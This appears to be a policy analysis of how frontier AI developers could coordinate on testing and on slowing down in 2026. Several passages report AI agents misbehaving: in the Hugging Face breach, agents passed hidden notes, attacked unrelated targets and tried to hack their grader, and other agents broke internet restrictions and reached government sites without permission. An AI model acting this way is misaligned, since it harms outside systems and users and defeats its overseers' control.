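Developers could agree on how to test models without agreeing on how fast to build them, and common tests might even shorten the wait for a responsible release. Coordination therefore need not cause the delay that people usually assume when they defend the race for bringing benefits sooner.

Suppose a developer working alone needs 12 weeks between the end of training and a responsible release. It spends four weeks designing tests for dangerous abilities, six running them and two convincing large customers that the results are sound. If the whole industry uses the same tests, the developer has them ready when training ends and customers already know what a pass means, so the wait falls to six weeks. The developer doesn't fall behind its rivals while testing, because they have to run the tests too. If it knows the requirements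 in advance, it can also build the model to meet them, which is quicker than finding a fault at the end and retraining.

A developer that ran no tests would still release its model six weeks earlier. A common rule can therefore make responsible release faster, though still slower than release without tests, and it slows down any developer that currently skips them.

Common tests can also have common faults, like the testing company's error behind the breaches at both Anthropic and Meta.

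### Five conditions and four strategies

Askell and colleagues compare what a company can expect from being careful with what it can expect from being fast, and derive five conditions for cooperation that each make being careful more attractive.

| Condition | What changes for a company | A present-day measure that could help |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | It is more confident that its rivals will be careful | Published safety frameworks, which show what rivals have promised |
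| Shared upside | It gains more when everyone is careful | Sharing safety information, so that companies don't repeat each other's work |
| Low exposure | It loses less if it is careful and its rivals are not | Pledges to donate windfall profits, which make losing the race less costly |
| Low advantage | It gains less by being the only one to rush | Licensing, under which a government can block an unsafe model |
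| Shared downside | It expects a worse result if everyone rushes | Compulsory incident reports, which make the damage harder to ignore |

These measures can reinforce each other. In the prisoner's dilemma described at the start, only a penalty above 1 makes a company careful. If shared testing reduces the burden of being careful by half a point, the payoffs from care rise from 3 and 0 to 3.5 and 0.5, and any penalty above 0.5 is enough. Shared testing alone would not end the dilemma.

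Askell and colleagues also proposed four strategies. The first is to correct false beliefs about what others want, because companies may not know that they share a worry. The "Pacing the Frontier" statement did some of this. The second is for companies to work together on research they all need, as they do when they exchange information about threats. The third is for companies to open their work to outside scrutiny, for example by letting the government examine a model before release. Askell and colleagues suggested doing this gradually, so that no company risks much at any one step. The fourth is for governments and others to reward high standards or punish low ones. New York will use fines, and Askell and colleagues suggested giving careful companies early access to the newest computing hardware.

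### Safety frameworks and shared warnings

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and several other developers publish safety frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to write one. Rivals can read a company's framework to see which tests it has promised to run and which results should make it hold a model back. Writing a framework takes little time, but the tests and safeguards delay release, as does any pause after a model fails.

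A company can get around its own framework by running weak tests, reading unclear results in its own favor, or changing the framework before a promise becomes hard to keep. For example, a rival that had slowed down because it relied on Anthropic's commitment to pause would have been at a disadvantage when Anthropic dropped that commitment.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 the members agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats from people who might misuse them, and worrying new capabilities. If one company finds a way to trick its model into giving advice on weapons, the others can try the same trick on theirs within hours. Sharing the finding takes almost no time and can save a lot. But each company decides what to report, and may prefer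 to withhold a fault that would embarrass it or reveal what an unreleased model can do.

A company also has to recognise a warning before it can share one. Nolan reports that OpenAI researchers traced the Hugging Face breach to early May, when agents struggling with security tasks began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The agents later used the notes to pass on partial attacks and divide up the work. OpenAI disclosed the breach on 21 July. If it had understood the notes in May and told other developers, they could have started checking their own tests more than two months earlier.

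### The government's 30-day review

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), offers developers a government review before release. A developer can ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using a classified test of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the developer helps the government choose. These partners get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure such as banks and hospitals.

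The order was a change of course for the White House, which in 2025 had expected a hands-off policy to win the race with China (Klare, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, 2026). It was also a compromise. Trump had rejected a stronger draft in May, hours before he was due to sign it, according to the lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

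The law firm Skadden, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), advised developers to consider allowing for the 30 days in their release schedules. The actual delay could be shorter if a developer finished its own tests during the review, but officials encouraged companies to submit models that were almost ready for release, which leaves less work to do in parallel. Mills reports that the government also wants to limit employees' access to a model during the review. This could slow the developer's research as well as its sales, though it would also reduce the danger from internal use.

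If all the leading developers wait 30 days, none falls behind the others. But they lose ground to the makers of open-weight models, which the review does not cover. If Anthropic had waited another 30 days to release Claude Fable 5.1, its lead over Kimi K3.1 Pro would have been 63 days instead of 93.

The order does not authorise compulsory licensing, so in principle a developer can avoid the review by not taking part, but in practice this may be difficult. *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) reports that the administration forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models from the market on 12 June, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was waiting for government approval by the end of the month. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also argues that the voluntary programme has become compulsory in effect. That would make it more like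 a common rule that no developer could opt out of. But a developer could still keep a dangerous model for internal use, or change a model after the government had examined it.

### Rules that smaller developers cannot read

A developer can prepare for a test only if it knows what the test requires, but the White House has not published its review framework. People who heard officials describe it told Mills that it covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities that pose national security risks but does not clearly define either term. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that it was still unclear in October whether developers could share covered models with foreign governments. If they can't, they may find it harder to use other countries' testing institutes.

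Smaller companies have complained most. Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that officials generally left these companies and open-source developers out of the discussions, although Fortune (2026) reported that "a variety of smaller companies" attended a briefing in August. Semafor reported that companies that were not briefed might stay out of the review because they know too little about it.

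In September more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked Trump to publish the framework. They accepted that some parts might have to stay secret, but warned that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could entrench those companies' models (Americans for Responsible Innovation et al., 2026). Open-weight developers avoid the delay because they are excluded, but they could lose out because customers may prefer a model that the government has approved.

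Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued for White House records on its framework for reviewing AI before release. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, including a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The government had reached an agreement with the group in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

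Keeping test questions secret stops developers from training models to answer them. But that is a poor reason to withhold definitions, deadlines and the rules for choosing partners, which developers can know without seeing the questions.

### A standards body or a licence

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who led Google DeepMind until that summer, proposed a standards body that would test frontier models across the industry. Siegler (2026) reports in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that other AI leaders endorsed the idea. Such a body could give customers comparable results for every model and run tests that a small developer could not afford to design.

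How long a shared testing body delayed releases would depend largely on its staff and computing power. If developers submitted ten models a month and each took a week to test, a body that could test only two at once would fall further behind every month. Developers might then press for shorter tests. A body that relied on industry funding might also set standards that its largest members already met, and a member that disliked a result could leave. Askell and colleagues thought government backing might explain why the nuclear industry's mutual inspections had worked better than the chemical industry's safety programme, since a regulator could punish nuclear operators that fell short.

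In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes that the government regulate frontier models the way the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power would have to undergo outside testing in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other dangers grow faster. The government could block a model's deployment if it found an unacceptable risk in any of these areas. Developers would also have to protect their models from theft and promptly report serious incidents.

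A government agency could test models itself or license private companies to do it. Private testers could hire quickly and compete to find better methods. They might also compete by being lenient, because a developer that can choose its tester has reason to pick the one most likely to pass its model. The agency would have to check their work and revoke the licences of those that missed obvious dangers.

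A threshold based on computing power is easy to apply, but better training methods can produce a model below the threshold that is as dangerous as one above it. Amodei also recognises that officials could abuse the power to block a model, and he wants protections against political favouritism. The dispute over Anthropic's withdrawn models shows why developers might insist on such protections.

He does not set a time limit for the tests. Elsewhere in the essay he complains that new drugs typically spend seven to eight years in the regulatory process, and he proposes ways to shorten it. Licensing AI could be just as slow if the agency faced more criticism for approving a bad model than for delaying a good one. A published deadline would help if the agency had enough staff to examine each model properly in that time.

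### The state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that make part of this compulsory. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and protect whistleblowers. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours for incident reports and applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The Illinois law also takes effect at the start of 2027. It will be the first state law to require yearly independent audits, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

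None of the three laws makes a developer wait for a state's permission before releasing a model, so they cause little delay. They affect the race mainly by making developers' promises more reliable. A California developer that ignores its own framework now breaks the law, so its rivals have more reason to believe what it has published. But the developer still writes the framework. It could promise very little, or it could weaken the framework before releasing a risky model as long as it published the change and its reasons.

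The penalties are also small. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, and Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Public embarrassment would probably hurt a developer more than the fine. The revenue threshold would also exempt a new developer that had raised billions of dollars but sold almost nothing.

### Sharing the winnings

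Companies could also agree in advance that whoever wins the race will give away part of any enormous profit, as O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020 with the Windfall Clause. This pledge makes coming first less important without delaying releases or requiring tests.

Bova and colleagues added the clause to Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which the leading company cuts back on safety to stop the second from overtaking it. Suppose that each company pledges a share *τ* of the prize and values a dollar given to good causes at *v* dollars of its own. If there is no disaster, the winner gets (1 − *τ*) + *τv* and each loser gets (1 − *τ*)(1 − *e*) + *τv*, where *e* is enmity. Winning is therefore worth (1 − *τ*)*e* more than losing, and a larger pledge reduces this difference.

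If everyone in the earlier example, with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, pledges half the prize and *v* is 0.8, the difference between winning and losing falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The leader can then be completely safe without being overtaken, and the pledge leaves both sides better off.

| | Leader's safety | Leader's expected payoff | Each loser's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pledge | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
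| Half the prize pledged | 1 | 0.9 | 0.65 |

Bova and colleagues also looked at companies that sign before they know who will lead. With two companies, the same enmity and a *μ* of 2, each gains from pledging the whole prize if it values a donated dollar at about 60 cents or more. With five companies, their formula gives a threshold of about 33 cents. The race is more dangerous with five, so each company has more to gain from making it safe. Once the companies know their positions, some pledge will benefit all of them whenever the race is unsafe and they value a donated dollar at 50 cents or more.

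In the model, the clause takes effect only if every company signs, so no company loses by signing first, but a single refusal would defeat it. The larger difficulty is getting the winner to pay. A company with AI powerful enough to earn such profits might also be able to resist a court, or it might spend the money on expansion and report no windfall. Rivals would also have less reason to pay for a company's safety if an accident hurt only that company.

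A limit on investors' profits could have a similar effect. OpenAI adopted one in 2019, under which returns above the limit would go to its non-profit parent, but abandoned it when it reorganised in 2025. The limit applied only to OpenAI, so it did not make losing to one of OpenAI's rivals any less bad.

### What happened in aviation

American aircraft makers and airlines asked for federal regulation in the 1920s because they thought the public would not trust flying without it. Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in 1926. The industry kept growing under regulation, and airlines worldwide went from carrying about 310 million passengers in 1970 to about 4.5 billion in 2019. Over roughly the same period, flying became more than 20 times safer. Barnett (2020), in *Aviation Safety*, estimated that one passenger died per 350,000 boardings between 1968 and 1977, and one per 7.9 million between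 2008 and 2017.

Better engines, navigation and training account for much of that improvement, and the industry might have grown faster under looser rules. But a competitive industry still grew under strict testing, and safer flights probably attracted passengers.

The evidence for sharing information about near misses is stronger. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

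In 1976 the FAA and NASA started a confidential safety reporting system for the whole aviation industry. Pilots, controllers and others send reports to NASA, which removes their names before passing on the lessons. The FAA usually does not penalise people for an unintentional violation if they report it within ten days. The system has collected around two million reports without holding up aircraft. A later partnership between the FAA, airlines, manufacturers and unions used shared data to choose safety improvements. It reported that the risk of death on US commercial flights fell by 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008, though some of that fall would have happened anyway.

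AI developers could copy this system without slowing down, but they would need an organisation that, like NASA, neither competes with them nor punishes them. The Frontier Model Forum consists of rivals, and the state laws require reports to governments that can impose fines.

Certification is much slower. The FAA typically takes five to nine years to certify a new type of aircraft. Even five years is almost 20 times the lead that Claude Fable 5.1 had over Kimi K3.1 Pro. Aircraft designs also change little once in service, while AI developers replace their models every few months. An AI licence would have to be granted within weeks and cover small updates without repeating the whole process each time.

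Certification was especially difficult for small manufacturers. In 2013 a committee of regulators and industry representatives found that the cost of certification was keeping useful safety equipment out of light aircraft. The FAA responded in 2017 by replacing many detailed design rules with standards for how an aircraft must perform, and let manufacturers choose how to meet them. AI regulators could similarly require a model to resist certain kinds of misuse without prescribing the safeguards.

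Certification also failed to protect passengers from the effects of one race. Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. Boeing wanted to keep pilot training short, and it promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work, and the company did not fully explain to regulators how its new flight-control software worked. That software contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. In 2020, a US House committee found that pressure to compete with Airbus had affected Boeing's decisions on the aircraft.

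American airlines could not fly the 737 MAX for 20 months, and the crisis cost Boeing more than $20 billion. In 2019, Airbus delivered 863 aircraft and Boeing delivered 380. European regulators had previously relied on much of the FAA's work, which saved both sides from repeating tests. After the crashes, they insisted on their own review, and European airlines waited about ten weeks longer than American ones for permission to fly the aircraft again.

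## The attempts of 2026 to slow down together

Shared tests do not limit how fast each developer can build its next model. In 2026 several developers also proposed pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capability so that safety research and institutions can keep up.

Anthropic made an early case for slowing down together. On 4 June, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote on its blog that Claude was producing more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase, and that engineers were delivering about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. They thought this was leading towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design, build and train their own successors. Fortune (2026) described the post as a call for an industry-wide pause, and noted that Anthropic was preparing to go public.

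In "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter signed in July, AI company employees asked only for preparations. These require very little of a company, so the letter is good evidence that people inside the companies were worried, but it reveals little about what they would give up.

In August, after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. By 11 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies. Siddiqui (2026) noted in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that the rivals might be hard to persuade.

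### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors. The second was the Hugging Face breach, in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Amodei wanted every frontier developer to act as if the breach had been its own.

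His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order.

| Step | Who has to act | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators with employee-like access | Each developer | Anthropic has begun working with them |
| Democratic coordination: common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress | Developers in democratic countries, with their governments' support | A voluntary accord on controls and audits, with no limit on speed |
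| Global coordination | The United States and other democracies, with authoritarian governments | US steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents |

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination in the second step would be legally difficult and would need government support.

*AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reported that other company heads, including Altman and Elon Musk of xAI, joined the call within two days. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), Altman said that shifting the focus to safety would have drawbacks but was worthwhile to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly. This reason concerns the whole industry's reputation, and it would apply even if a rival's accident could not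 physically harm OpenAI.

Supporting a slower pace in general is a much smaller commitment than accepting a particular limit, because it leaves open how much to slow down, who would check, and what would happen to a company that cheated. Hassabis's July proposal for a standards body was more specific, but the body would not limit how fast anyone built models. He also no longer led Google DeepMind, so his support could not commit Google.

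### What embedded evaluators can do

Amodei wants embedded evaluators to check that a developer keeps its safety promises, to report incidents, and to help judge whether its training methods produce safe models and whether the finished models are safe. He names METR, a research group that tests AI models, as the kind of organisation that could do this. There is a precedent in banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors alongside a bank's staff.

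An outsider who sees only finished models cannot tell whether a developer has slowed down. An evaluator inside the company could see when a training run started, how much computing power it used, and whether researchers were already using the new model to build the next one.

In the stag hunt described at the start, a company does better by being careful if it thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to be careful. If evaluators' reports raised OpenAI's confidence that Anthropic would be careful from 40 to 80 per cent, OpenAI would slow down. The same reports would not change OpenAI's decision in the prisoner's dilemma.

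Anthropic's evaluators give its rivals information about Anthropic, but Anthropic gets the same information about its rivals only if they admit evaluators too. According to Amodei, Anthropic had started working with its evaluators by 30 November, and he wanted Congress to make evaluators compulsory for frontier developers. How much Anthropic's evaluators reassure anyone will depend on whether they can publish their findings without the company's consent, and on whether it could remove them after a critical report.

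### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists the companies at the meeting as Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Nvidia earns most of its money by selling chips to the others, so it has the least to gain from a slowdown.

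The companies agreed to four layers of oversight: a company's own controls, internal audits, outside audits and its board of directors. They also promised protections against AI systems gaining unauthorized access, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Amodei has since written that the accord also advocates industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators.

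The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), so a company that breaks its promises faces no penalty under it. It also doesn't limit the pace of AI development, which is why Gan's model predicts that it would not slow the race. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". On the same day, Trump backed a rapid expansion of data centres, which would give developers more computing power for the race.

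The accord could still matter if the government backs it. Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, and Open Magazine reports that the White House is considering giving the accord legal force. The outside audits could also reassure rivals, as embedded evaluators might, if the auditors published their results. An audit that only a company's own directors read would probably make that company safer, but it would give rivals no more reason to trust the company.

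### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay. He still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he proposed federal legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing in general. Under his proposal, states could pass stricter laws in most areas, and a developer that complied with the federal law could still be liable for harm it caused by carelessness.

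He also announced that Anthropic had delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pre-training is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that the company wanted better security for the model's weights (its trained parameters) and better alignment, so that the model reliably does what its developers intend. He says that no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the decision.

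Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is almost half of the 93 days by which Claude Fable 5.1 preceded Kimi K3.1 Pro. But Anthropic loses the full six weeks only if its next model comes out that much later. The company can use the time to prepare data and improve its methods, which might shorten the training or make the model better.

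Anthropic also adopted an experimental waiting period. After training a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using the model for research that makes later models more capable, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). A fixed wait slows a company more as its research accelerates. Suppose each generation of AI helps to build the next. If a generation takes ten weeks, the wait stretches it to 12 and slows progress by a sixth. If automation cut the ten weeks to two, the wait would stretch them to four and halve the speed. However good its models became, the company could not produce more than 26 generations a year.

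The limit has gaps, since Anthropic decides which of its models advance the frontier, and its researchers can keep using the previous one during the wait. Two weeks is also a small part of the cycle at today's speeds. Roger Dearnaley, commenting under StanislavKrym's post, thought Anthropic was also making a sacrifice by moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to alignment and safety.

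### Whether a year can be found

Critics who want a slower race thought Amodei's second essay did too little. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei about liability and state laws but not about Anthropic's wider strategy. He argues that by staying in front, Anthropic encourages its rivals to copy its safety practices but also to race to superintelligence. He thinks the harm outweighs the benefit, because he considers even Anthropic's practices far from adequate.

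In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, calls the essay a step in the right direction. He believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably need an international agreement. He favors pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating. If China refused, he would want research to resume as slowly as possible without the United States losing its lead.

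Amodei's own figures support part of this objection. In September he hoped that pacing would gain "an extra year or two" for safety research. In November he wrote that American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If China keeps to its present speed, the most time American developers can gain without falling behind is equal to their lead. With a 12-month lead, they could work at half speed for 24 months before China caught up, and would do 12 months' work in that time, a gain of 12 months. At three-quarters speed, they would do 36 months' work in 48 months, which is also a gain of 12 months.

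A slowdown in the United States alone could therefore gain a year at most, and usually less. To gain two years, the US government would have to slow China down with tighter chip controls, which Amodei also wants, or persuade China to slow down too.

### OpenAI's moving cap

A few hours after Amodei's second essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a proposal. They want limits on how much more intelligent than people AI may become, which would rise as confidence in safety grew. Developers would also have to show that they had adequate safeguards before their models passed each new capability threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Altman and Brockman want the developers to agree on the limits.

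OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for a cap on the grounds that a system far beyond human understanding might be beyond human control, even if its developers had aligned it perfectly. But it favors continuing the race, calling it imperative to keep building smarter AI and crediting competition with driving progress and helping to prevent a concentration of power.

OpenAI suggested perplexity as the measure for a cap. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text, and a better model has a lower perplexity. If a model gives a probability of one in four to each word that actually comes next, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words.

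OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that the measure is hard to compare between companies, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch. One difficulty is that models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well overall, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 80. If the first model's perplexity is 4, the second's is about 5.7. Regulators could correct for this, but they would also have to choose a text that no developer had used in training. OpenAI's published figures come from its own internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

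Pachocki also accepted that perplexity misses much of what a model gains by reasoning step by step before it answers. A developer that reached the cap could keep making its model more capable by training it to reason better.

OpenAI did not explain who would enforce the cap, and 凤凰网 notes that the proposal has fewer details than Anthropic's and does not mention government involvement. If the cap rises with the industry's confidence, the companies that would profit from a higher cap would help decide when to raise it. Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on technology and education, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that "there are no limits".

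### The September pause and what it cost

Altman and Brockman also cited their own restraint, writing that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, although this significantly hurt its competitive position. The pause began on 20 September, according to SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), an AI-written digest of a Verge report. An agent in training had found a gap in OpenAI's restrictions on internet access and used it to reach public chatbot services, which exposed users' images. In other incidents, agents had accessed government websites without permission.

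Outsiders can't easily confirm how much the pause hurt OpenAI. The third quarter ended ten days after the pause began, so that quarter's strong revenue reflects little of its effect. Google took first place on the Artificial Analysis index a few weeks later, but it might have done so without the pause. OpenAI was short of computing power in September and, as Siddiqui reported, had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. If it could use the idle training chips to serve customers, the pause also brought in some money.

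OpenAI had good reason to stop regardless of what its rivals did, because a developer whose models are breaking into other people's systems faces lawsuits and investigations if it carries on. Most of the other pauses of 2026 also made sense regardless of what rivals did.

| Developer | When | What stopped | What led to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August | Frontier training, some of it for two weeks | The Hugging Face breach |
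| Anthropic | After tests in July | Training of unreleased models, for several weeks | Its own breaches and a British government test |
| OpenAI | From 20 September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Unauthorised internet access |
| Anthropic | November to January | Pre-training of its next model, for at least six weeks | A higher safety standard, with no incident |

Only the last of these looks like pacing. The others were closer to a factory stopping its machines after an accident.

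### Whether the race slowed

A pause by one company does little to slow the industry. Suppose two developers are level and a third is two weeks behind. If one of the leaders stops for six weeks, the next advance arrives on time because the other leader is still working. If both leaders stop, the third developer makes the advance two weeks late. The delay reaches six weeks only if all three stop together. The leading developers were about this close in late 2026, and no public evidence shows that they all stopped at once.

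Developers kept releasing new models. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks, a pace Artificial Analysis described as a continuing acceleration. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, the same month it put off training the next generation. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, within about ten weeks of halting work on its most capable models.

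These release dates are a poor measure of progress inside the companies, so they don't prove that the calls for restraint had no effect. A release reflects decisions made months earlier. If a model takes five months from the start of pre-training to release, one that came out in November began in June, before Amodei's first essay. A developer that started no new training runs in November and December would have no gap in its releases until the following April.

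A release may also be a small update to an older model. Four releases in seven weeks might contain less progress than one major release, and a developer could split the same improvement into more versions to stay in the news.

Anthropic's suspension of general releases, announced on the day of the second essay, could make the race look slower than it is, because the company can still use its unreleased models for research.

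On the available evidence, the race did not slow noticeably in 2026. Anthropic's delay may have a small effect in 2027, unless its competitors use the time to pass it.

### What real restraint would look like

The best evidence of a joint slowdown would be a fall in the computing power that all the leading developers use to make their models more capable, confirmed by people with access to the records. A fall in total spending on computing would not be enough, because that total includes serving customers and safety research.

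The evaluators would also need to see a developer's plans before the developer announced a delay. Training runs often start late because chips arrive late or the data isn't ready, and a company could present an ordinary delay as a safety measure. No outsider can tell from Amodei's essay whether Anthropic's next model would have been ready for pre-training in November, but an evaluator who had read the schedule in October could.

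A pause that ends on a chosen date is weaker evidence than one that ends when the developer has met a standard. Anthropic's pause is between the two. It will last at least six weeks and has a stated purpose, but the company itself decides when the model is secure enough. Restraint would also have to cover internal use.

The hardest test of a company's delay would come when a rival pulled ahead. A company that kept to its delay after losing first place and while losing customers would show that it valued safety more than its position.

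### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

The developers mostly talk as if they were in a stag hunt, asking for common standards and ways to check compliance. OpenAI argues that shared standards would keep cautious companies from falling behind. Companies in a prisoner's dilemma would talk the same way, so these statements don't show which game the developers are in.

On 30 November, OpenAI proposed an agreed cap with no enforcement. Such a cap can work only in a stag hunt, where each company wants to keep the agreement as long as the others do. Amodei asked the same day for legislation, which could work in either game if the penalties were large enough. His request suggests that he does not expect evaluators and good examples to be enough, though he may just be worried about companies that would never join voluntarily.

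Anthropic's six-week delay is some evidence against a pure prisoner's dilemma, though not strong evidence, because the company acted alone and had no new accident to respond to. Better security protects Anthropic's own lead from theft, so the delay may partly benefit the company, and a company about to sell shares has reason to look careful. Small first moves also make sense in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each company can reward the others for restraint and punish them for a lack of it.

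Rivals' responses to Anthropic's six-week delay would be better evidence of whether the race is a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. A company that sees good evidence of Anthropic's restraint should slow down too if the race is a stag hunt, but use the six weeks to get ahead if it is a prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic announced the delay only at the end of November, so neither response could have been visible by early December. Google's autumn releases are weak evidence that it was indifferent to Amodei's first call, because most of the work on them probably came before it.

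The length of the slowdown probably determines which game the developers are playing. A developer that stops alone for six weeks can still catch up, and one that carries on while the others stop gains only a six-week lead. A developer that stopped alone for four months could fall behind models that anyone can download. If all but one stopped for a year, the one that carried on might gain a permanent lead, especially if its models were speeding up its research. Embedded evaluators might reassure developers enough to cooperate on a short delay. But over the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain, cheating would be so rewarding that developers would probably need a common rule with penalties.

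## Whether competition law permits agreed restraint

An agreement among developers to slow down could be illegal even if it left all of them, and the public, better off. Competition law (antitrust law in the US) generally forbids rivals from agreeing to compete less, even when competition is a prisoner's dilemma for them, as in a price war. A court might not make an exception for AI developers, even though they have better reasons to stop racing than firms have to end a price war.

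### What section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Since almost any contract restrains trade a little, the Supreme Court has long read this as banning only unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff must prove that separate companies made an agreement, that it unreasonably restrains trade, and that it affects commerce between states or with other countries. Private plaintiffs must also show that the loss of competition harmed them, and those who win damages receive three times their loss.

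A developer that slows down on its own has made no agreement, even if it saw a rival slow down first. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that similar behaviour by rivals cannot support a lawsuit without facts that suggest an agreement. But companies can make an agreement without signing anything or meeting. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight and asked them to impose minimum ticket prices. The Court held that the distributors had conspired because they knew the plan called for joint action and went along with it.

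Courts condemn some agreements outright, including those to fix prices, limit output or divide up customers. The plaintiff doesn't have to prove that such an agreement harmed the market, and the companies can't defend it by showing they had good reasons. The Justice Department can also prosecute it as a crime, and executives can face up to ten years in prison.

Courts weigh most other agreements under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The companies can answer that it also helps competition, for example by making a better product possible. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have produced the same benefit.

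Safety does not automatically count as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that low bids would lead to careless work and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court replied that the law "precludes inquiry into the question whether competition is good or bad". Developers who argued that competition makes AI dangerous would be making almost the same argument as the engineers.

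### Limiting progress and limiting output

When oil producers agree to pump less, buyers pay more for each barrel. If AI developers agree to improve their models more slowly, the price of a subscription may not change, but subscribers get a worse model than they would have under competition.

The US government has challenged an alleged agreement to delay technology before, when in 1969 it accused the largest American carmakers of conspiring to hold back the development and installation of pollution controls. The carmakers settled without admitting wrongdoing, so no court decided whether such an agreement broke competition law. If the carmakers did delay the controls, they prolonged a danger to the public, whereas AI developers would be delaying a technology to reduce a danger.

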